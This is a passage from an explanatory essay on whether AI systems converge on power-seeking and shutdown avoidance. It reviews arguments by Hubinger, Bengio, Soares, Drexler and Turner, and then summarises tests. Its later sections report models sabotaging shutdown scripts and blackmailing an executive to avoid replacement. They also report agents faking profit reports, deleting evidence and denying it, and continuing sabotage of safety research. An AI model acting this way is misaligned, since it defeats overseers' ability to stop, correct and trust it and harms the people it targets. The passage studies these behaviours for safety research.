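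The training score therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. A model may still not get there, because its computing power is limited and learning to factor enormous numbers, for example, would improve its predictions of very few pages. Better prediction may make the characters a model can portray more capable than any human author, but it doesn't give the model an aim.

Hubinger and colleagues see a danger in asking for such characters. Suppose someone gives a powerful predictor the heading of a research paper that solves a problem far beyond human scientists. The model has to estimate who would have written the paper, and the most likely author may be an advanced AI. If it predicts that this AI would be deceptive, the most accurate continuation is a deceptive paper, even if the predictor itself has no goal of deceiving anyone.

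The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that very good prediction requires steering. To predict how a physical system will behave, one may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even deciding which thoughts to have, and in what order, is a kind of steering.

Choosing a useful order of thoughts involves some planning, but it is very different from trying to control events outside the computer. Experiments are a better example, because a predictor might need new data, but people could decide which experiments to run. Bengio and colleagues propose that an AI should estimate how much each possible experiment would teach us and leave people to run the experiments. This would be slower than letting the AI run the laboratory.

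### Predictions that make themselves true

During training on fixed text, a model's predictions cannot affect what it predicts, but they can once people read and act on them. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts stock prices. If it forecasts a fall and its users sell their shares, the price may fall because of the forecast.

There can then be more than one correct answer. Suppose a model publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it announces 10%, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance of failure really is 10%. If it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance really is 99%. Both forecasts are honest, but they don't score equally well:

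10% forecast: 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 = −0.33

99% forecast: 0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01 = −0.06

A model that chose its forecast to get the best expected score would announce 99% and ruin the bank. It would need no long-term plan, only the aim of making this one forecast as accurate as possible. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a model would generally push the world toward predictability, and note that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones".

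They don't claim that models will behave this way. In its training data, a model never sees its own forecast change an outcome, so training neither rewards nor penalizes it for taking its influence into account. How it would treat a forecast that could affect the outcome depends on how its training carries over to new situations. Developers could also create the incentive by accident. If they released several versions of a model and kept the most accurate, they would favour versions whose forecasts were self-fulfilling.

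One remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the bank example, this rules out a forecast that causes the failure it describes. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may give a forecast for a world where something strange has happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI.

### What reinforcement learning adds

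Reinforcement learning on tasks makes the score depend on what the model's output achieves. Suppose developers ask a predictive model to repair faulty programs, and in one attempt out of 100 it switches off a time limit, because human programmers sometimes do that. These attempts succeed 90% of the time, and the others 45%. In a simplified form of training, each round reweights the two kinds of attempt in proportion to their success rates. The odds of switching off the limit start at 1 to 99 and double every round, so the share of attempts that do it rises from 1% to 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten.

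More training on the original text would have kept the share near 1%, however well the trick worked. The model got the idea from the text, and reward made it common. Reward would also eliminate the trick if a checker always caught it and scored the attempt zero. This partly fits the directionless view, because developers choose what to reward. But they may not know that switching off the limit helps, so they may reward it by accident.

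At this point the model has a habit, which isn't necessarily a goal. The habit might apply only to time limits, or it might be part of a broader tendency to remove whatever gets in the way of finishing a task. Both would look the same in training, as the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun.

Salib and Goldstein expect this kind of training to weaken the reassurance that imitation provides. They compare it to the training of AlphaZero, which found strategies that people sometimes couldn't understand, and suggest that language models' human-like goals could drift as developers optimize the models to succeed at tasks that can be checked automatically. Training on human feedback also rewards effects, in this case on the person who judges the answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that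 this amplifies any drives a model has picked up by imitation, and so encourages outputs that steer the world instead of answering honestly.

### Models before and after further training

If these arguments are right, the further training should change how models respond to shutdown and to chances to gain power. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), an early study by Perez and colleagues in 2023 found that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The study used questionnaires, though, and a model's answers may differ from what it would do.

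*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) compared three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model at each of two sizes. The base version had only learned to predict text. Developers had tuned the Instruct version to follow instructions and the Thinking version to reason at length. Hoscilowicz gave each model 76 written scenarios about behavior such as escaping shutdown, copying itself or avoiding monitoring. One added instruction encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act and finish its objective, and another told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. A second AI model then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed a strategy such as deception or shutdown avoidance. The table shows how often answers did so, excluding nonsensical ones.

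| Model | Told to preserve its ability to act | Told to accept being overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, base | 66% | 24% |
| Smaller, Instruct | 72% | 4% |
| Smaller, Thinking | 82% | 10% |
| Larger, base | 60% | 25% |
| Larger, Instruct | 82% | 3% |
| Larger, Thinking | 73% | 4% |

The base models proposed such strategies in most scenarios when the instruction encouraged them, although nobody had rewarded them for achieving anything. We should expect this if human text contains many characters who would do the same. After further training, the models proposed these strategies more often when encouraged and much less often when told not to, so the training seems mainly to have made them better at following instructions.

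The results show little about the effect of reinforcement learning. When told to accept being overridden, the Thinking models did slightly worse than the Instruct models, but only by about one to four answers at each size, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into gaps this small. The models also only wrote about what they would do. No test omitted both instructions, so we can't tell what the models would have proposed without them.

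Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, found a large difference in the opposite direction from the one expected from the argument about reinforcement learning. They asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that had better test scores. Each model answered once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed successor, with the same scores both times. They counted a case as self-preservation if the model favoured keeping the old system when playing that system but favoured replacing it when playing the successor.

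The larger Qwen3 Instruct model did this in 76.6% of cases and the Thinking version in 33.2%, although both came from the same base model. The Thinking version was not far above the 25% expected from a model that answered by tossing a coin. But much of the improvement may come from reasoning before answering. When Migliarini and colleagues turned off the reasoning of a smaller Qwen3 model, its rate rose from 41.6% to 85.6% without any change in training. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot.

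The test may also measure how faithfully a model plays its assigned role more than whether it wants to survive. To be counted as self-preserving, a model playing the successor has to argue for its own installation, even though the successor isn't running yet and has nothing to preserve. A lawyer who argued for whichever side hired her would get the highest possible self-preservation rate. This behavior looks more like that of a simulated character than that of an agent protecting a goal.

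Neither comparison takes one predictive model and varies only how much developers reward it for succeeding at long tasks with tools. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning affects specification gaming. Gaming became more common after this training in all four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner compared.

### Scientist AI

If the danger comes mainly from rewarding outcomes, developers might try to build a very capable system without such rewards. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in it. It would have two main parts, one that generates theories to explain the data and one that uses those theories to answer questions. People could use it for research or as a check on AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that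 the action would do harm, and a surrounding program would block the action if that chance was too high.

An ordinary language model wouldn't be suitable, because it learns to continue text as people would. The proposal therefore changes how the training data represent what people write. If someone has written "this drug is safe", the system would learn that a certain author made this claim on a certain date. It would then use all its evidence to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. This could let it explain lies and pleas for survival without learning to produce them.

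The 2026 version adds a requirement, called consequence-invariance, that training never reward or select a predictor because of what happens after people use its predictions. The system may still forecast the effects of its answers. When several answers would each come true if given, as in the bank forecast, a separate program that people can inspect would choose among them.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor:

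chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be grouped by how far they fall short of the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. R is expected to be tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to cause a catastrophe.

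This counting argument for safety faces the same difficulty as the counting arguments for danger. Networks that add correctly are extremely rare too, but training finds them. Rarity alone therefore provides little assurance. The argument depends mostly on C, which would be small only if nothing in training favours dangerous predictors. Consequence-invariance is a good reason to expect that, but nobody has yet measured C for a working system. The 2026 paper also sets out what converting the training data must achieve, but it doesn't give a complete method for doing it.

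A more practical worry is that people might build such a system into an agent. Bengio and colleagues accepted in 2025 that feeding the system's answers and new observations back into its next question would make it an agent. Asking it for plans could also bring back the risks of instrumental goals. Suppose a company asked which steps would be most likely to double its profits and had a program carry out the answer. The predictor itself would not be pursuing profit, but the combined system would choose actions for their expected effects, and the best plan might include making itself hard to stop. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not prevent such use. The check on harmful actions could catch a dangerous plan, but only if the company kept the check switched on.

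### Two readings of how today's models began

Today's strongest models began as next-token predictors. People who think intelligence has no direction of its own can take this as evidence that broad knowledge and much of the ability to reason can come from training that doesn't reward any outcome in the world. Any persistent aims in the finished systems would then come from the text they learned to imitate, or from what developers did after that training, rather than from intelligence itself. Developers could in principle make different choices at that later stage.

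People who find the convergence argument convincing can accept most of this history and draw a different conclusion from it. After training models to predict text, developers rewarded them for succeeding at tasks and connected them to tools, because customers wanted work done. A predictor that has already learned how people acquire money, evade supervision and break into computers has less left to learn when training begins to reward results. Its lack of aims at the first stage is therefore little reassurance about how it will behave after the later training.

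Bengio's position combines the two readings. The Scientist AI is possible only if a system can be intelligent without having goals, and he and his colleagues proposed it because the leading companies were giving their AI systems goals as fast as they could.

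## Whether long and difficult tasks require a system with goals

AI companies want systems that can finish projects lasting weeks or months, and the two sides disagree most sharply about whether such a system must have goals. If it must, the convergence argument will apply to the most useful systems that companies build. If systems without goals can do this work, developers could get most of the benefit while avoiding much of the danger.

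### Why long tasks call for persistence

Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* that AI systems will come to want things as they get better at long tasks. He uses "want" as he and Yudkowsky do in their book, for a system that keeps steering toward an outcome whatever gets in its way. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. He thinks long projects involve so many surprises that only a system this persistent is likely to finish them.

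Arithmetic supports him. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and almost no chance of completing 1,000. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it has a 90% chance of completing 100 steps with no unrepaired mistakes, and a 37% chance for 1,000. To repair a mistake, the agent has to compare the present state of the project with the intended one and reduce the difference, which is what Pinker calls control.

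*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some preliminary evidence from simple tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Models' scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, in which AI agents fix faults in real software. But models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most things, so the correlation doesn't show that long tasks depend on adaptability in particular.

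Soares also argues that the outcome a system pursues need not be the one its developers trained it for. Early humans behaved as though they wanted to spread their genes, but they wanted things like good meals and admiring friends, as became clear when people invented birth control. An AI could likewise do well in training because it persistently pursues several things that usually accompany success. Soares writes that it would treat people trying to shut it down as one more obstacle to its plans.

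A reviewer commenting on the post accepts that the ability to do long tasks is linked to wanting things, but lists three ways to avoid disaster. The AI might want to act with integrity more than it wants to finish the task. Its wants might take a form that doesn't make betraying people attractive in new situations. Or people might decide not to build AI systems that carry out long projects on their own.

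The step from persistence to resisting people seems to be the weakest one. A good builder works around bad weather and late deliveries but stops when the client cancels the job. Ignoring the cancellation wouldn't make anyone better at building. Long tasks therefore require a system to overcome many obstacles, but not to treat every instruction to stop as one of them. Whether an AI makes this distinction depends on its training, and rewarding only finished projects does little to teach it.

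### Pressure on tools to become agents

One way to avoid the problem is to build AI that only gives advice. Holden Karnofsky, an early proponent of this idea, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver free to ignore it. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools will lose out to agents. For example, drivers would rather be driven to their destination than be given good directions to it.

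Gwern's economic argument is mostly about speed. If a person accounts for half the time a trading firm takes to make each decision, even an infinitely fast program could only double the firm's speed. People can also make the results worse. In a form of chess where each player has a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

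*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a world of AI services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could do, including developing new services. Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler explains how such services could carry out a very large project. Several models propose competing plans, and people choose among them with advice from other models. Specialized systems then do pieces of the work within fixed budgets, while others monitor for problems. People reached the Moon in much this way, although nobody understood the whole project. Drexler accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would favour gathering resources and preserving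 itself, but he denies that high capability requires such a system.

The speed argument and Drexler's argument may apply at different times. Suppose a project takes 98 hours of work and two hours of human decisions. Removing the people would save only 2% of the time, so there is little reason to do it. But if AI does the work 100 times faster, the work takes about one hour, and the two hours of decisions become two thirds of the total. Removing the people would then make the project three times as fast. The incentive to give up human control therefore grows as AI improves, unless the human decisions are valuable enough to justify the delay.

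Drexler also says that limited tasks don't produce convergent instrumental goals, because a system that has to finish on time and on budget should use fewer resources. This answers the worry that a system will seek unlimited resources well, but it is less convincing about shutdown. The coffee robot's task is small, and the robot still has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Drexler's design would have to ensure that a component loses nothing when someone stops it and gives its task to another component.

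Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more convenient. An agent can do anything a tool can do, by giving advice and taking no other action. A system also learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, how long to think and which experiment to try next. However, many of these choices take place inside a computation. A model that decides which part of a photograph to examine is choosing an action in some sense, but it doesn't need a goal that lasts after it has finished with the photograph.

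*Tools want to become agents* describes another way for a tool to become an agent. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan should make good use of everything that person controls, including the tool itself. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool act on its own. The person could refuse, but only by giving up the plan that looked most likely to work.

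### Systems that lean toward an outcome

A system can fall between a tool and a relentless agent if it promotes an outcome without taking every chance to bring it about. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls such systems pseudo-agents and points out that every real system is one to some degree, because working out the best possible action in every situation would take too much computation. Her spectrum has a thermostat near one end and, near the other, a system that would fund research, influence the local culture and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

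Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but nothing in it would lead it to look for strange new ways to do it. She also doubts that customers will want the most relentless systems. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways, and if relentless systems do a lot of damage, people have a reason to buy something milder.

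Reflexes alone wouldn't be enough for a system to complete a long project. Just 20 yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in more than a million ways, and a designer couldn't write a sensible response to each. But Grace also describes more flexible pseudo-agents. An AI working for Walmart might forecast demand and plan strategy, yet never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because it wasn't designed for that kind of behaviour. It would persist, but only within a limited range of methods. Carlsmith's electrical grid system is similar. In both cases, it is doubtful whether a system that understands the other methods would keep ignoring them.

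### The coherence argument

Some people expect pseudo-agents to turn into relentless agents because inconsistent choices waste resources, as they did for Omohundro's traveller who kept going in circles. An example called a money pump shows how. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, and will pay one cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and 100 cents.

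| Trade | Fruit it now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | 100 cents |
| Swaps the apple for a pear | Pear | 99 cents |
| Swaps the pear for a banana | Banana | 98 cents |
| Swaps the banana for an apple | Apple | 97 cents |

It has the same fruit as before and three cents less. After 33 rounds it has one cent left.

Omohundro's version of this argument relies on a theorem about agents whose choices are consistent in four ways. Such an agent can compare any two options, and its preferences do not go in circles. If it prefers one option to another, it still prefers the first when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. A small enough change in the probabilities does not reverse its preferences. Any agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. If training or self-improvement removes wasteful inconsistencies, the argument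 goes, advanced AI will behave this way too.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that very little about behaviour follows from the theorem. A robot that only twitches also maximizes a utility function, one that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all others. No one could show that it was losing anything by its own standards. Drexler makes the related point that even trivial agents can easily meet the theorem's conditions. The argument for danger also needs the assumption that the AI cares about something like the number of paperclips in the world, which the theorem doesn't establish.

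The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the inference that an agent that avoids exploitation must maximize expected utility. The fruit example suggests one gap in this inference, since an agent with circular preferences could refuse any trade that would give it back a fruit it had already paid to get rid of. It would stop at the banana, having lost two cents, and nobody could drain the rest of its money.

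Grace adds that an inconsistent system might not be good at repairing itself. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with how it values oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences still go in a circle. She expects most repairs to help more than this, but how quickly a real system would become consistent is an empirical question.

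The coherence argument therefore gives fairly weak support to the claim that long tasks need goals. Long tasks require consistency for a more direct reason, which is that an agent that keeps undoing its own work won't finish. But the agent only has to be consistent about that task. A system could manage a building site without wasted effort and have no settled preferences about anything else.

### Whether the danger is in the plans

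Another argument is meant to avoid questions about what AI systems are like inside. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger (2023) asks the reader to imagine choosing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with each plan's probability depending only on its length. Bensinger thinks that if the chosen plan would achieve some extremely ambitious result, such as inventing a way to run a fast, working copy of a human brain on a computer, carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone.

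He gives several reasons. A plan that achieves something so hard will usually involve gaining knowledge and technology that could be used for many other dangerous things. Such a plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats. People could be both a resource and a threat, since an AI could use their bodies and the things they need to live, and they could build a rival AI. He writes that "the danger is in the cognitive work" rather than in some special feature of agents.

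Turner's January 2026 essay, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, replies to this argument. He distinguishes it from instrumental convergence, which is about what most goals would lead an AI to do, whereas Bensinger's claim is about most of the plans that would achieve one hard goal. Turner accepts that the world determines which plans would work, but says that any claim about which of them an AI will choose is partly a claim about the AI. An AI averse to lying will choose a different plan than an AI that hates people.

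Suppose 1,000 plans would achieve a goal, and 990 of them are dangerous. A random choice would be dangerous 99% of the time. But suppose the AI first rejects 99% of the dangerous plans and none of the safe ones. About 10 dangerous plans remain alongside the 10 safe ones, so a random choice among them is dangerous about half the time. If the AI rejects 99.9% of the dangerous plans, the figure falls to 9%. The risk depends heavily on both the number of dangerous plans and how the AI selects among plans.

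An AI that considers only safe plans may be less likely to succeed, and Turner calls this drop in its chance of success the alignment tax. When safe plans are easy to find, the tax is close to zero and any danger comes from the AI. When a task can't be done safely at all, such as torturing everyone forever, the danger comes from the task. Most useful work is somewhere between these extremes, and whether an AI will accept a lower chance of success to stay safe depends on its training.

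A reader of the essay replied that the number of dangerous plans could still be the best first explanation of what will happen. If you close a sliding door between two containers of gas, you won't trap 55% of the particles on one side. A device that tracked every particle could do it in principle, but people don't have such a device. The dispute is over whether AI training is more like closing the door or building the device.

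Bensinger claims that current methods will produce systems whose plans are more like random samples than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans. His argument now depends mostly on this claim, which seems doubtful for models that start by learning from human writing. Turner allows that a weaker version could be true, that developers who train an AI very hard for success will get one that picks dangerous plans, largely because so many such plans exist.

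A critic of *The Problem*, the introduction to extinction risk from Bensinger and his colleagues, finds a similar mistake there and calls it "diagnostic dilution", which means replacing what you know with something vaguer. For example, you could treat the number of children a stranger has as just any whole number that fits in 32 bits of computer memory. Nearly all such numbers are above a million, so you would conclude that the stranger probably has more than a million children.

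The critic applies this to an AI that builds football stadiums. Such an AI is goal-directed in some sense, and goal-directed agents in general may tend to eliminate anyone who threatens their plans. But suppose only 2% of possible goal-directed agents are stadium builders, and that none of these would eliminate anyone, while all the others would. The chance for goal-directed agents in general is then

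0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

A figure of 98% for the whole group is compatible with 0% for the systems we wanted to know about.

Other readers objected that a stadium builder would have to deal with trespassers, dishonest contractors and hostile officials. This is true, but human builders handle them with fences and lawyers. A better objection is that some tasks have no natural end. An AI told to maximize the stadium's income would have more reason to seek power than one that only had to build it. The critic also accepts that the argument could work if AI systems that become good at long tasks also acquire the general traits of goal-directed agents. That claim about how training generalizes needs its own evidence.

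### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticizes the idea that training must generalize in this way in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). As he describes the usual argument, developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the model learns either to want power or to reason its way to seeking power whenever it gets a task. He thinks that people who hold this view mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof.

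Amodei objects most to the hidden assumption that an AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal." He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more psychologically complex. Models pick up many humanlike motivations and characters from the text they learn to predict, and later training seems to select among these more than it gives them a new goal. Developers can also teach a model how to do its work, rather than leaving it to find any way of achieving the goal.

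This last point matters most for long tasks. A model that has learned to write software as good programmers do could understand that more computers would help, and still keep writing software. People, too, often follow an argument for an unusual course of action, find no fault in it and feel no inclination to act on it. But this protection depends on developers training the model's methods as well as its results. If they reward a model only for whether its software works, it will learn whatever methods earn the reward.

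Amodei thinks that dangerous AI is a real possibility, but that no one can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even likely. He expects some unwanted behaviour to be focused and persistent, and says that AI systems become more coherent over long periods as they get more capable, because longer tasks require it. In his examples, a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else.

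### Measuring incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to determine whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into bias, which is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance, which is how widely the results scatter around their average.

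error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

For example, suppose three AI systems each try four times to keep a room at 20 degrees.

| Temperatures reached | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 24, 24, 24 | 24 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 22, 22, 26, 26 | 24 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 16, 16, 24, 24 | 20 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

The first system behaves as though it had the wrong target. The third is right on average but never in any single attempt.

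Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, SWE-bench, and questions about behaviour related to AI risk. On all these tasks, the models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was not just because harder questions take longer, since longer attempts at the same question were also much more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

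Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

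Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some evidence against viewing AI as a relentless agent, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

Incoherence is the share of a system's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. If squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although total error falls by 90%. The results are therefore compatible with Amodei's statement that models become more coherent as they take on longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues note that random errors build up over a long run unless something corrects them. A system that finishes longer tasks must be correcting more of them, which is the kind of persistence Soares had in mind.

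The measure also doesn't distinguish an aimless system from one that aims at the right target and often misses. An archer whose arrows scatter evenly around the bullseye has a goal, but would have an incoherence of 100%.

Rare but deliberate harm would look incoherent too. Suppose an agent does what people want in 99 attempts out of 100, and in the other one carries out a careful plan to escape their control. If we score the escape as 1 and everything else as 0, the average is 0.01. The squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099, so the incoherence is 99%. But the agent may have pursued its plan consistently throughout that one attempt.

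Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers, where they believe the training objective matched what people wanted. They worry that where the two don't match, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. They therefore think their results make it more important to study specification gaming, in which models exploit flaws in their objectives.

### Evidence that would favour each answer

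An agent that completes a long task without trouble is weak evidence for either side, because both expect such agents to exist. Researchers could learn more from how agents respond to different obstacles as their tasks get longer. They could block an agent's progress with a broken tool in some trials and with an instruction to stop in others. If agents that were better at getting around broken tools also got around instructions more often, this would support Soares's view. If they became steadily better with tools while still obeying instructions, it would suggest that long tasks need only a limited kind of persistence. The test would be most informative when disobeying would clearly help with the task and the agent didn't suspect it was being tested.

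Drexler's proposal needs a direct test, in which one team gives a difficult project to a single agent that runs for months and another divides the same project into limited tasks, with people choosing among plans. If the divided version usually cost about the same and worked about as well, companies could avoid long-running agents without giving up much. If it fell further behind as the models improved, Gwern's economic argument would look stronger. Researchers could also use these projects to estimate Turner's alignment tax by measuring how much less often agents succeed when reviewers reject every unsafe plan.

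Researchers could also look for patterns in the failures. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one attempt out of 100, across tasks as different as bookkeeping and drug design. Failures with nothing in common would look like accidents, but if they tended to leave the agent with more money, wider access or less supervision than its task required, they would be evidence of convergence even if they were rare.

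## What language-model agents have done in tests and incidents

Since 2025, researchers have put language-model agents in situations much like the coffee robot's, where the agent has a task to finish and is about to be shut down. Some of the agents interfered with the shutdown. In the summer of 2026, other agents attacked real people and companies while trying to pass tests.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

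Palisade Research, which also ran the chess tests, gave models a series of simple maths problems. The model fetched each problem with a command, and partway through it received a warning that its next request would run a script that switched it off. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026).

Palisade published its first results in May 2025. Although Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's codex-mini got around it in 12 runs out of 100, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from other companies complied. When Palisade left out that instruction, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted in 9 runs out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

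A larger study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (September 2025), covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow it, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the governance of AI agents. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

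*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also discusses what such tests can show. The tests support the claim that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. The argument for existential danger depends on systems resisting shutdown even when their actions would lead to a catastrophe, and a model that stays on to answer a few more maths problems is weak evidence for that.

### The threat of replacement

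In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), each model handled email for a fictional company and had instructions to pursue a goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model with another system and was having an affair. Anthropic deliberately left the model few ways other than blackmail to prevent the replacement.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. *The Law of Stop* recounts that in a more extreme version of the test, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

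In a control test where nobody threatened to replace the model and the company's plans didn't conflict with its goal, no model resorted to blackmail, so the models had no general habit of blackmailing people whenever they could. When Anthropic told the models that their replacement would pursue the same goal, many rarely or never did anything harmful, but some, particularly Gemini 2.5 Flash, still blackmailed the executive.

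Most of the models therefore seem to have resisted mainly for the sake of the task, while the exceptions look more like models imitating a threatened person. The exceptions aren't clear-cut, though, because some of them argued, with little evidence, that the replacement might not share their goal.

### Unclear instructions and familiar stories

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, offers a simpler explanation of Palisade's results. The models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but no instruction about which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting.

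This makes a drive to survive a less likely explanation, because a model that wanted to stay on for its own sake would still have wanted to after the clarification. It weakens the convergence argument less, because the coffee robot doesn't value survival for its own sake either, and a clearer instruction could also change its behavior by raising W, the value it places on obeying.

In Palisade's larger study, some models kept interfering with shutdown after explicit instructions not to. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions. Such instructions are not a very reassuring safeguard if they work only with the right wording and position.

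Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when the warning added that they would never run again. A model aiming only to finish the maths problems would have no reason to resist more, since shutdown would stop it from finishing them either way. The result fits the idea that models imitate the text they were trained on, because people in stories fight harder when they are about to die.

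*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) notes that researchers have discussed shutdown resistance as a case of instrumental convergence rather than a sign of self-awareness. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that stories about AI with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Gefter's example is a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television, in which GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Gefter calls his version "wildly misleading".

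Another result from Anthropic's study is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are merely playing a role. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. A model that was merely playing a role would have no reason to behave better on concluding that the scenario was fictional. The pattern would arise if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, or if its remarks about the situation follow from what it is already inclined to do.

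### What later tests measure

*ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether agents comply with a shutdown request that arrives while they are working. But an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would count as fully compliant. The test also covers only goals given in the agent's instructions, while the people most worried about AI have in mind goals that a model picked up in training.

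Studies also differ in what they call resistance. Zhang and colleagues' *SurvAIval* test distinguishes open resistance (such as pleading or proposing alternatives), delay, covert resistance (such as misreporting results) and direct intervention to stop the shutdown. They record separately how far the agent went, because an agent can object and then carry out the shutdown anyway. A study that counts every protest will report a far higher rate of "self-preservation" than one that counts only sabotage.

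Some later tests have found serious misbehaviour. *The Law of Stop* describes work by Lu and colleagues (2026), who tested models in 1,000 scenarios where the models' survival was at stake. In a related case study, financial agents that faced dismissal faked their profit reports, overwrote the data that would have exposed them, and then denied doing so.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage research on AI safety. When sabotage was already under way, however, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as an older model, Opus 4.6. AISI adds that it tested a limited number of scenarios and can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they suspected a test.

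### The UK AI Security Institute incident

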